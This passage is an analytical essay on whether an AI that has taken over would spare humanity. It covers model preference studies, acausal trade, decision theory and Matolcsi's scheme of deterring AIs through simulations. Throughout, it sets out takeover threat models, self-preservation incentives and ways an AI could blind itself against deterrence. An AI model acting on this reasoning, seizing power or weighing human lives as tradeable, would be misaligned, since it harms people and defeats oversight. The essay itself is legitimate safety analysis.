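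P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by exactly the amount under the square root sign's final value, so that the fraction is 1, the model picks x about 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models, which suggests that preferences become more coherent as models improve.

The most widely reported results concerned human lives and showed preferences that no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

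Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, N, as a ln N + b. If two nationalities have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If b differs by 0.23, a model with an a of 1 would trade 1.26 lives for one, while a model with an a of 0.1 would trade ten for one. A model whose utility rises slowly with the number of lives can therefore appear to have an extreme bias when it has only a slight one. Forcing a choice may add to the effect, since a model that values two lives equally still has to pick one.

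Later work supports the finding that models' preferences are coherent, but casts doubt on what this means for their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar exercise with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. The researchers then ran behavioural experiments based on these rankings and reported a gap between what the models preferred and what they did.

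Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted the same type of model to the preferences of a wide range of AI systems, in a study reviewed in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). They also looked for a zero point on the scale, so that they could call an experience good or bad rather than just better or worse than another. They were studying the wellbeing of the AI systems themselves, but a zero point for outcomes involving humanity would be useful here, because a ranking alone can't distinguish an AI that mildly likes having people around from one that would prefer them gone but dislikes other things more.

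These experiments are weak evidence about a future takeover. Asking a model about ten lives or a hundred doesn't show whether it would give up a billionth of a universe, which is the quantity Greenblatt and Christiano care about. Developers had also trained the models to give acceptable answers. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI can behave nicely 95% of the time for reasons that won't apply once it has the power to reshape the world. The experiments do count against the idea that a trained AI will have no preferences about people, since training seems to leave models with consistent ones, some of which nobody intended. That makes complete indifference a little less likely, but it also makes an AI more likely to want something from people that they would hate to give.

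### Preferences that would harm people

An AI might pick up strange preferences about humans in training, and these could be dangerous even if they were friendly. An AI that wanted people to be permanently pleased with it might rewire them, as in Greenblatt's example, or replace them with beings who were easier to please.

One commenter thought an AI's other faint wishes undermined the whole argument from small motives. If a faint wish to preserve humanity can make an AI act, a faint wish to do something else with Earth should too. The AI might want to maximise economic growth there, or obedience to the law, or the amount of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Any of these wishes could displace people, and commercial training seems at least as likely to produce them as a wish to leave people in peace. Greenblatt replied that the AI could still shelter the humans using very few resources.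 That works if the AI's competing wish is about the planet, but not if it is about the people themselves, because sheltering them elsewhere wouldn't satisfy it.

Greenblatt put the chance that such motives would kill many people at about 8%, and the chance that they would cause extinction at 4%. His estimates are low partly because he expects an AI, on reflection, to endorse something less specific than a preference about the condition of the people now alive. But Habryka gives almost the same reason for expecting kindness towards existing people to fade. If reflection removes an AI's odd fixations on these people, it may also remove its fondness for them.

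Greenblatt could answer that respect for existing agents is a general principle, which would cover aliens and other AIs as readily as humans, while an AI's desire for humans who approve of it is a quirk of training that a thoughtful AI might outgrow. That is plausible if the AI's kindness is based on a principle. But if the AI is fond of humans only because its training was full of them, its kindness is also a quirk that it might outgrow.

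## Whether other civilisations would pay for human survival

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else wanted them to live and had something the AI wanted in return. Humans under a dominant AI would have little left to offer, so the offer would have to come from aliens, or from humans in some other history that went better. Most of these trading partners could never meet the AI or send it a message. Acausal trade is the idea that they and the AI could still make a deal, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

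### Trading without contact

Suppose Ada and Ben each rule a galaxy, and the galaxies are too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. Ada loves temples and Ben loves gardens, and each cares how many exist anywhere, including in places they will never see. Ada's galaxy has good soil but poor stone, and Ben's has good stone but poor soil. Each has a spare planet, which is worth 1 to its owner if developed to the owner's taste, or 3 to the other ruler if developed to the other's taste. If both develop their planets to the other's taste, each gives up 1 and gains 3, and so ends up better off by 2.

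Neither can check on the other or punish cheating. But suppose each understands the other's mind well enough to predict it. Ada can then decide to plant gardens only if she predicts that Ben will build temples. Ben gains nothing by planning to cheat, because Ada would foresee it and not plant them. Her decision must actually depend on the prediction, because if she would plant gardens whatever Ben was like, he would get them without building any temples.

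The predictions don't have to be perfect. If Ada predicts Ben correctly with probability r, he expects 3r − 1 from helping and 3(1 − r) from not helping, so he should help if r is above two thirds.

### Which decision theories allow it

Many philosophers would say that Ben should keep his planet anyway, because Ada has already made her prediction by the time he acts and he can't change it. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, but people who take only the second tend to get $1 million. If you maximise expected money and treat your choice as evidence about the prediction, you should take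 only the second box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes the two classic positions. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives you the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed whatever lies outside your control. If Ben follows evidential decision theory, he builds temples, because doing so is good evidence that Ada has planted gardens. If he follows causal decision theory, he doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) begins by asking whether reason really requires people to take both boxes.

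Soares favours a third approach, functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer rather than another. Ada's prediction is in effect a run of Ben's procedure, so if the procedure outputs "help", she predicts that Ben will help, and he does. Soares admits the theory is unfinished, and it has critics. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports that philosophers sympathetic to the online community where the theory is popular often complain about that community's mistakes in decision theory.

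Under a related approach, updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in. This matters for human survival because both parties would know who had won before they acted, much like the traveller in the puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the traveller dying in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. Once safe in town, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, so a traveller who reasons causally never gets the lift.

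None of these theories makes an agent kind. Soares made this point in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which he published in 2022 under the username So8res. In his variation on Newcomb's problem, the first box always contains the million, whatever the predictor expects, so an agent using his preferred theory takes both boxes. It takes one box in the original problem only because that gets it more money. Likewise, it will spare humans in a trade with a distant civilisation only if that gets it more of what it wants.

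### Cooperating with strangers

Ada and Ben each needed a good model of one particular partner. Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that distant agents can have a reason to cooperate without such a model. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason much as you do. When you decide to help others with their goals, you learn that these agents have probably decided the same.

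He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each choose, without talking, between taking $5 and giving $2 to every other player. Each gets $5 if everyone takes and $38 if everyone gives. Your giving can't cause anyone else to give, but if it is evidence that raises each other player's probability of giving by d, it is worth $38d to you on evidential grounds. That beats $5 once d exceeds about 13%. With a million players, d only has to exceed 0.00025%. A very weak correlation might therefore be enough to justify giving in a universe with very many agents.

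An AI that accepted this argument would put some effort into other agents' goals, expecting agents elsewhere to do something for its own goals. Humans would benefit only if enough of those agents cared about things like the survival of a defeated species. The benefit would also depend on how closely the AI's reasoning resembles theirs. Humans may hope for rescue because they would rescue others. Soares compared humans who reason this way to a child who watches a firefighter at work and says, "I'd do that too if I were big and strong." The child may reason slightly like the firefighter, but deserves almost no credit for the rescue.

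### Who might pay

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research list parties that might trade with an AI for human survival, including aliens it eventually meets, distant civilisations it never meets, and humans in other branches. A branch is one of the parallel histories that exist if the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right. People in some branches may have built an AI that shares their values. They could use part of their universe to make whatever a hostile AI in another branch wants, if that AI spares the humans there. Greenblatt thinks most of these parties might have better uses for their resources, but that a tiny fraction of the parties could be enough.

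Trade with aliens the AI meets is the simplest case, because it needs no unusual decision theory. The AI keeps something aliens might want to buy, and they pay on delivery. Soares expects this to matter much more than any acausal scheme. But if Matolcsi is right that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, an AI expanding towards them at nearly the speed of light wouldn't meet them for about 50 million years. An impatient AI wouldn't bother, and even a patient one would find it easier to store brain scans than to keep a population alive for that long. Buyers might be satisfied with the scans. One commenter on Soares's post noted that aliens who cared about physical continuity would have a reason to pay for living bodies, but the AI would have to guess this long before it met them.

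It is also unclear why aliens would want humans. Soares expects some to buy them out of kindness and others for reasons of their own, perhaps to reshape them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought even kind aliens might not help, because they would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader gave a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens would motivate the AI to spare people, whether or not the aliens ever met the AI, and a 1% chance that trade with humans in other branches would. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was more hopeful, and guessed that acausal insurance had a 30% chance of saving humanity to a substantial extent if nothing using fewer resources did.

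### The break-even price

Let p be the share of branches in which humans win, and suppose that an AI takes over in the rest. Each of these AIs gives up C by sparing its humans, and each winning civilisation pays R towards the AIs' goals. If an AI cares equally about what happens in every branch, the deal gains it pR and loses it (1 − p)C. It should therefore accept if

R > C(1 − p)/p

If p is 20%, humans lose four branches for every one they win, so the winners must give more than four planets for each planet the AIs leave alone. Soares accepted essentially this condition in his discussion with Greenblatt. If humans survive in one branch out of X and offer a fraction 1/Y of their universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(XY) is more than it would lose by sparing people.

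The formula assumes that the winners pay if and only if the AI spares its humans. If sparing them raises the chance of payment by only one percentage point, the winners must offer a hundred times as much, which is more than 400 planets for one.

If the AI kept people alive, it would probably lose more from the delay than from giving up a planet. The table uses Ord's figures for delays of a month and a year. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

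| Share of branches humans win | Payment per unit the AI gives up | Share of winners' universe, for a month's delay | Share of winners' universe, for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 56 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1.5% | 18% |
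| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 3.8 × 10²² | more than everything | more than everything |

Humans who won would have to give up little, unless victory was very rare. If they divided the universe equally among eight billion people, any 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it. That share would be enough to compensate for a month's delay as long as humans won in at least one branch in about 660.

### Whether the outcome was already settled

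The last row of the table comes from Soares's reply to a commenter who had suggested this trade. He wrote that if humanity was 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory, the winners would struggle to buy the losers a single star with all their matter. This fits Ord's estimate of how many stars are within reach. If sparing people means a month's delay, 36 coincidences would already be too many, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion.

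Soares's best guess is that if Earth is doomed, it would already take more than 75 such coincidences to save it, though he says he hasn't thought about this in detail. He distinguishes how uncertain we are from how many branches succeed. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may think that a fifth of branches succeed, or that there is a 20% chance the problem is easy enough for nearly all branches to solve and an 80% chance that nearly none do. Soares suspects the second. If he is right, then when an AI has taken over, there are probably hardly any successful branches to pay it.

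His opponents argued from his own career, assuming he thought his work lowered the risk by at least one part in ten billion. Whether someone like him is born can depend on a single quantum event, so one coincidence could shift the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. This makes his figure look implausible over a few decades, but it doesn't show that the winners could spare enough for a rescue. If only one branch in ten billion succeeded, they would have to give up about 15% of their universe to make up for a month's delay.

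Soares replied that 75 was the point at which a star becomes too much to offer, not an estimate. His claim that the odds were obviously worse than that applied only to people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. He agreed that 75 coincidences could change a great deal if they began fifty years earlier, because different people would be born. But winners whose history split from ours that long ago would be more like distant cousins, and they would have many more lost populations to choose from. People whose history split from ours most recently are the most likely to care about us in particular, but they are also the most likely to have died too.

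### Insurance before anyone knows the odds

Greenblatt tried to avoid this problem by having civilisations make the deal before they know how competent they are. In his example, three planets each face an independent 50% chance of takeover, and their inhabitants would each give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that avoids takeover will give resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing their people. Each species then dies out only if all three planets are taken over, so its risk of extinction falls from 50% to 12.5%.

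Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join a health insurance pool. The smoker might argue that everybody would have wanted insurance before they knew who was ill, but the others could answer that they don't smoke. He thought competent civilisations would notice that they were competent before agreeing to anything, and would be suspicious of a contract that required them not to think too hard about it.

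Greenblatt's example depends largely on the planets' risks being independent. If aligning AI is equally hard everywhere, the three planets might all win or all lose, and insurance would save nobody. Greenblatt expected some correlation but not that much. Even in the worst tenth of cases where humans lose, he guessed that more than one in a thousand civilisations in a similar position would keep control, and that they could easily spend enough resources to save the rest. Soares thought it quite plausible that failures were far more correlated than this. Neither had evidence from more than one planet, so it is hard to say who is closer to the truth.

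### Too many AIs to pay

Soares also objected that hostile AIs won't all want paperclips. Perhaps humans survive in 1% of branches, while another 1% end up with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors can't easily tell what killed the humans in other branches, so they don't know what to offer.

Matolcsi's answer is for the winners to choose whose goal to serve by lottery, with each goal's odds equal to the fraction of hostile AIs that hold it. If a fraction q want obelisks, the obelisk AIs gain pqR from the payments and lose (1 − p)qC by sparing people. The q cancels out, so the break-even price is the same however many goals there are.

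This works only if the winners' lottery matches the AIs that actually arise. Soares compared achieving that match to guessing the positions of gas molecules that were once squeezed into a corner of a box. It is easy to write down a plausible arrangement, but hardly any would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If only one in a thousand of the goals the winners thought likely ever occurred, they would have to offer a thousand times as much.

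Matolcsi was sure this was wrong and offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares conceded while they were working out the terms. Among other things, Matolcsi had persuaded him that the winners could wait until a real species in their own region was about to build a hostile AI, and use that AI as their sample. Soares still thought being sold to nearby aliens was the better way to picture the scheme, but he accepted that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation rather than whim was not vanishingly small.

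Others may also bid for Earth. An AI that had taken over elsewhere and wanted staples might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if an AI here that wanted paperclips turned one planet into staples. Matolcsi doubts that many could outbid humans for Earth, because an AI with linear returns has no reason to value Earth above other planets, while many humans would give a whole galaxy for it.

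### Whether the winners would rather spend at home

Soares's remaining objection was that the winners might not want to give up resources to save humans. He asked why they would trade half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of "Fun" when they could spend that half on fun directly. He guessed that one big universe was more than twice as good as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in one room than in two. The objection is right for an agent with linear returns, which would lose by giving up four planets to save one.

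People whose values have diminishing returns can see this differently. One commenter said he would take a certain utopia of 100 million people that included his family over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Someone with these preferences would give up a great deal to insure their family against takeover. Matolcsi, who has some sympathy for the total view, says that much of his moral outlook is still not wanting his friends and their children to die. He thinks only a few people need to feel this way, as long as the others let them spend their own share of resources.

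It is less clear whether they would still feel this way after winning. By then their own families would be safe, and the payment would help only people in branches they could never see, so Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. That seems plausible for someone who remembers being afraid, but less so for descendants born long afterwards.

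The winners might also prefer to recreate the dead at home. One commenter thought that anyone who wanted more worlds in which humanity survives could simulate Earth instead of paying an AI. Soares suggested that distant members of an insurance pool might do the same. This would satisfy someone who cares about how many people like us exist, but the people on the lost Earth would still be dead.

### Half a universe and a single star

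Much of Soares's 2022 post discusses a more ambitious bargain, in which people release a hostile AI from a box in return for half the universe. The AI has a reason to keep its promise only if people's decision to release it depended on whether it would. People who don't understand its mind well enough to tell would be just as likely to release an AI that would break its promise, so the AI would lose nothing by breaking it. Soares argues that anyone who could tell would understand minds well enough to build a friendly AI instead.

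Near the end, he considers whether people could at least get a star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. To refuse so little, the AI would need to be extremely confident that its captors had only been guessing. He thinks it could be, because about 75 bits of evidence would be enough and people leave plenty of traces when they guess. This is a good argument against bargaining with a boxed AI, but a much weaker one against a deal with winners in another branch, who could have superintelligent help in working out what the AI would do.

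A commenter complained that Soares's post begins as an argument against tiny shares of the universe, switches to half the universe, and nearly concedes the point about tiny shares when it returns to them. Near the end, Soares does allow that some distant aliens might have so much matter, with such diminishing returns, that they would trade some of it to save a few doomed species, but he thinks they would have many other things to trade for.

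A defender of the post replied that trade only multiplies whatever success humans have. It doesn't increase their total share across all branches, so it shouldn't make anyone feel better about failing to align AI. This is fair if what matters is how much of the universe humans control. But with p at 20%, successful trade would raise the share of branches in which people survive from a fifth to nearly all, and the winners would give up almost nothing.

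### Whether the AI would accept

An AI might ignore even a generous offer. An AI that reasons causally would see that killing people now can't change what happens in another branch. An AI that cares only about its own branch wouldn't value paperclips elsewhere, whatever its decision theory. One commenter said he cares only about his own branch, so this attitude isn't just hypothetical. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might well reason causally, and proposes paying such AIs inside simulations instead.

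Timing is another difficulty. The AI would have to spare people during the takeover or soon after it, before it became very good at predicting distant civilisations. If its early choices don't depend on what the winners will do, the winners have no reason to reward them. An AI that was unsure could protect people at first and decide later, but a commenter pointed out that most of the sacrifice comes early, while the AI's industry is still small.

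In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested how language models from several companies reason about such cases. Some questions had an agreed right answer, and others asked for a view on matters that divide decision theorists. Views varied a good deal between models, but each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with right answers also tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

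If that pattern held for much more capable AIs, they would be more open to distant offers. But the models had learned from human writing on the subject, and they were answering written puzzles, so they gave up nothing by choosing one box. An AI's view about Newcomb's problem also doesn't show whether it cares what happens in other branches.

### Payment for harm

Acausal trade could also work against humans. Suppose people refuse to release an AI that wants paperclips unless it promises them half the universe, and another laboratory is about to build an AI that wants staples. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the first AI could predict the second and offer it a quarter of the universe in return for the rest. The first AI would then get three quarters rather than half, the second would get a quarter rather than almost nothing, and the humans would get nothing.

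Outsiders might also pay an AI to hurt humans. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to harm a powerless group, but mentions threats as one possible reason. A distant agent could threaten to harm humans, or pay the local AI to harm them, to extract something from civilisations that care about them. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death.

Soares expects agents with a good decision theory to ignore threats. Suppose a threatener gains 5 if the victim gives in and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. If the victim gives in with probability g, the threat is worth making only if 5g > 1 − g, which means g must exceed one sixth. A victim who predictably refuses is therefore not worth threatening, but this protects the victim only if the threatener correctly predicts the refusal.

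If humans were known to pay for human survival in branches where AI took over, they would be attractive targets for extortion. The humans who won in other branches would have to distinguish an AI that would have destroyed Earth anyway, and wants compensation for sparing it, from one that threatens Earth only to be paid. Paying the second kind would encourage more such threats. Because of worries like this, one commenter advised Matolcsi not to make any binding promise yet. Matolcsi agreed, and promised only to support the scheme if humanity wins and no serious unknown problem turns up.

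Refusing to give in to threats would not stop a buyer who wanted to do something horrible to humans for its own sake. An indifferent AI would trade with that buyer as readily as with any other, so kinder buyers could protect people only by offering more.

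## Whether the fear of being in a simulation would restrain an AI

Acausal trade can't protect people from an AI that thinks its choices have no bearing on what distant strangers do. David Matolcsi proposes that the winners simulate the AI's situation, so that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it is, whoever runs the simulation can reward the AI for sparing people or switch it off for killing them.

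### From deterrence to payment

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants only to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone. Nelson's plan was to promise publicly in 2007 that, if a friendly AI arrived instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it was about to destroy humanity. If the copy went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished the calculation. If it repented and became friendly, he would let it finish the calculation. A real rogue AI would have read the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

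Nelson then made a broader promise, in case the first was badly designed. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and act as if he had made that one.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already published a human version in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, who is having the same experiences and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post about deterring rogue AIs in this way, suggests that Elga wouldn't have surrendered himself.

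Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it anthropic capture. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own position as an observer, not to the AI company.) He pointed out that the simulators needn't exist, as long as the AI thinks they might. *Message to Any Future AI* adds that simulations might be nested to an unknown depth, so an AI that escaped from one still couldn't be sure it had reached the real world.

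Nelson's plan had two weaknesses. It suited an AI with a finite calculation to finish, because it could do the calculation just as well inside a simulation, but not an AI that wanted as many real paperclips as possible. That AI would gain nothing from simulated paperclips, so it might as well act as if its world were real. Nelson also asked the AI to become friendly, which would mean giving up nearly everything it wanted. Matolcsi avoids both problems by asking for one planet and offering several real ones in return.

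### Ten planets for sparing Earth

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a scheme in which a civilisation that has built a friendly superintelligence and settled a large part of its universe simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

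When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans, who must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years. If the rewriting is difficult, the AI may take as long as it needs.

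The AI has to make itself unable to harm people before it becomes much more intelligent, and before it tries to find out whether its world is real. Otherwise it could wait until it was sure, and spare people only if they were simulated. An AI that obeys the rule in the real world will probably work out later that it was never in a simulation, for instance once it has colonised more space than anyone would bother to simulate. By then it will be unable to harm people.

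If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing the simulation hypothesis too soon, the most it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed. He would still give the AI two planets if some humans survived in permanent freedom, or if it killed everyone physically but kept conscious copies of them running. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind.

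Let s be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability s and loses one with probability 1 − s. It should therefore spare them if

10s > 1 − s

which means s must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. At 10%, the AI expects to gain one planet and lose nine tenths of one. At 5%, it expects to gain half a planet and lose almost a whole one, so it takes Earth.

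The AI can therefore think that its world is probably real and still have a selfish reason to leave people alone. But this assumes that the AI values each additional planet equally, that it trusts the simulators to reward it, and that it would lose only one planet by sparing people.

### When the AI loses more than a planet

The last assumption is probably wrong, as Matolcsi recognises, because protecting people would delay the AI's expansion. If sparing people loses the AI C and the simulators pay it R, the condition becomes

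s > C/(C + R)

By Ord's figures, a month's delay would put at least 15 billion stars out of reach. Counting just one planet per star, a reward of ten planets would persuade the AI only if it thought the chance that its world was real was below 1 in 1.5 billion. Matolcsi therefore says the simulators should find out how much the AI expects to lose and offer it significantly more. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families to raise about one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. The table shows what happens if a single AI receives that much, in a universe the same size as its own.

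| What the AI loses by sparing people | Reward | Probability of simulation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 9.1% |
| A month's delay | Ten planets | All but 1 in 1.5 billion |
| A month's delay | One ten-millionth of a universe | 0.015% |
| A year's delay | One ten-millionth of a universe | 0.18% |
| A year's delay, with alien rivals as close as Matolcsi thinks possible | One ten-millionth of a universe | 9.1% |

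The larger reward makes the scheme look easier than it is, because the simulators can't give that much to the AI in every simulation. If they split the same total reward across a thousand simulations, each AI would get a thousandth as much.

### What the simulations add

Suppose humans win in a share p of worlds, and each winning civilisation runs N simulations and divides a total payment B equally among the AIs that pass. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the worlds that look like its own, then

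s = pN/(pN + 1 − p)

Running more simulations raises s but lowers the payment in each, B/N, and the two effects cancel. The AI should spare people if

B > C(1 − p)/p

This is the same break-even point as in a trade between branches. With p at 20% and a budget of ten planets, one simulation per winning world gives the AI a 20% chance of ten planets, so it expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8. A hundred simulations give it a 96% chance of a tenth of a planet, so it expects to gain 0.096 and lose 0.038. The ratio of gain to loss is 2.5 to one in both cases.

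Soares was therefore right to tell Matolcsi that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that cares about the whole of reality. In his example, humans survive in one branch in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there. If the AI counts worlds, it is a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real, but the surviving humans can still offer it no more than what exists in their one branch in a billion. Matolcsi accepts that accurate predictions could replace simulations when dealing with such an AI.

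He keeps the simulations because the first AI to take over may reason differently. An AI that follows causal decision theory would dismiss a deal with another branch, but in a simulation, its decision to spare people would cause the simulators to reward it. It only needs to be unsure whether it is in a simulation for this to give it a reason to spare people. That doubt is reasonable only if some simulations exist, and a large number would help with an AI that acts only on whatever it thinks most likely. With p at 20%, each winner would have to run more than four simulations before such an AI concluded that it was probably in one.

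Numbers also matter for an AI that mainly wants to survive or complete some limited task. Matolcsi hoped to get much more from such an AI than one planet. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it only left people alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. If the AI were certain to survive in the real world by keeping power, and had a 99% chance of surviving there after handing it over, it would do better to hand power over as long as s was above about 2%.

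Commenters thought this was too good to be true, because anyone else with enough computers could make demands of the same AI. The AI might then give everything it had to whichever simulators it considered most likely. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the plan would probably fail, though he thought the AI might think of human simulators first.

### Simulations run by the other side

A victorious AI could run simulations too. One commenter imagined it simulating young AIs that kill everyone and are then left to pursue their goals in peace. Before taking over, the AI would have foreseen these simulations, so it would not assume that any simulators must be friendly to humans. If AIs win in 99 worlds out of 100, each winning AI needs to run only about one simulation for every 99 that a winning human civilisation runs to make half of all simulations hostile to humans.

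Matolcsi replied that running the simulations doesn't take most of the resources, and that the AI running them would also have to outbid humans. This is right if the AI deciding whether to spare people adds up its expected gains and losses. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to being in a human simulation, 80% to being in a hostile one and 10% to being in the real world. If the hostile simulators pay nothing, it still expects to gain one planet by sparing people and lose a tenth of one. To change its mind, the hostile simulators would have to pay more than 1.1 planets to each AI that killed everyone.

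Even this wouldn't influence an AI that wanted the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. Its older self would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so handing them to a simulated copy would add no paperclips. An AI that cared about its own survival is different, because an older self could promise to keep every ruthless copy running forever. Matolcsi said he didn't know how to reason about that case. He still thought such an AI would spare people, because it would lose very little by doing so and would benefit if the simulators turned out to be human.

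Other simulators might want something else. One commenter asked why humans don't worry about what crows would want. If crows had evolved to dominate some other version of Earth, their descendants might reward simulated humans for treating crows well. Matolcsi answered that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing a war to primates and wished for a way to protect its family. Some of the people running the simulations he proposes may remember being afraid of AI. This makes human simulators easier to imagine than crows, but an AI might think of many kinds of simulator that no human has considered. Matolcsi concedes that it might then stop guessing and do what it originally wanted.

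### Promises nobody can enforce

The scheme also depends on future humans keeping Matolcsi's promise. A commenter pointed out that nothing anyone does today could bind humanity after it has built a superintelligence, so the promise is hardly a commitment. Someone else replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether future humans would keep the promise either, and could put the chance at 50%. On the formula above, this only doubles what humans would need to offer.

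The AI has to predict what the winners will do, and a promise is only one piece of evidence. Matolcsi says he wrote his essay mainly to provide such evidence, since a future AI may read it. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. A few forum users have said they would like to keep such a promise. The AI would know far more about human behaviour than they do, including how often people make large sacrifices to keep promises to strangers once the danger has passed.

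### An AI that doesn't care

An AI might find the argument ridiculous. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to give up a "nice, tangible planet" for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't be capable of a complicated takeover, but admits that some shrewd politicians would never take such an argument seriously either.

He thinks he is probably in a simulation himself, and has tentatively concluded that this shouldn't change how he acts. He says an AI's case is different because it would have a much clearer idea of what its simulators wanted. But if someone who accepts the argument can act as before, an AI could too, which is a further reason to doubt that the fear would restrain it.

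The blog on deterrence lists several ways an AI could be immune to the fear of being in a simulation. Developers who are sure that their own world is real might build that belief into the AI. An evolutionary process might favour AIs that ignore the possibility of simulation, because ignoring it is usually useful. The AI might also destroy the world before it considers whether it is in a simulation, or have a goal that concerns only things outside any simulation. The blogger thought the strategy would need a lot of luck but might still be worth trying.

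In a later discussion of Nelson's proposal, a commenter suggested that the AI could make itself immune on purpose, by removing its ability to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Another worked out when this would pay. Let b be its chance of completing its calculation if it takes over Earth, g its chance if it cooperates, and n the probability that it isn't in a simulation. If simulators always shut down an AI that has blinded itself, it should do so only if

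bn > g

If b is 99% and g is 95%, the AI would have to be more than 96% sure that its world was real. Blinding itself is therefore a bad bet only for an AI that already takes the argument seriously.

Even an AI that accepted the argument might kill a great many people to win. Matolcsi acknowledges that losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter very little to such an AI compared with losing the universe to a rival.

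### Deceiving minds and creating them

Soares thought the plan amounted to a threat against any AI that cared about what its own copies experience. The plan would involve creating copies of the AI and treating them badly unless they obeyed, and he expected a sensible AI to ignore threats. He thought a plan that worked only on an AI with the right kind of irrationality was no better than hoping for an aligned one. Another commenter warned that fooling young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones.

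Matolcsi denied that he was threatening anyone. He wants every simulated AI to be glad that it exists, and even one that refuses to cooperate would usually get a server. This defense is fairly convincing for an AI that wants paperclips, since the simulations give it a chance to gain planets and take nothing from it. The defense is weaker for an AI that wants only to survive, because Matolcsi would offer it no more than a 25% chance of survival if it harmed people, and it could easily see that as a threat of death.

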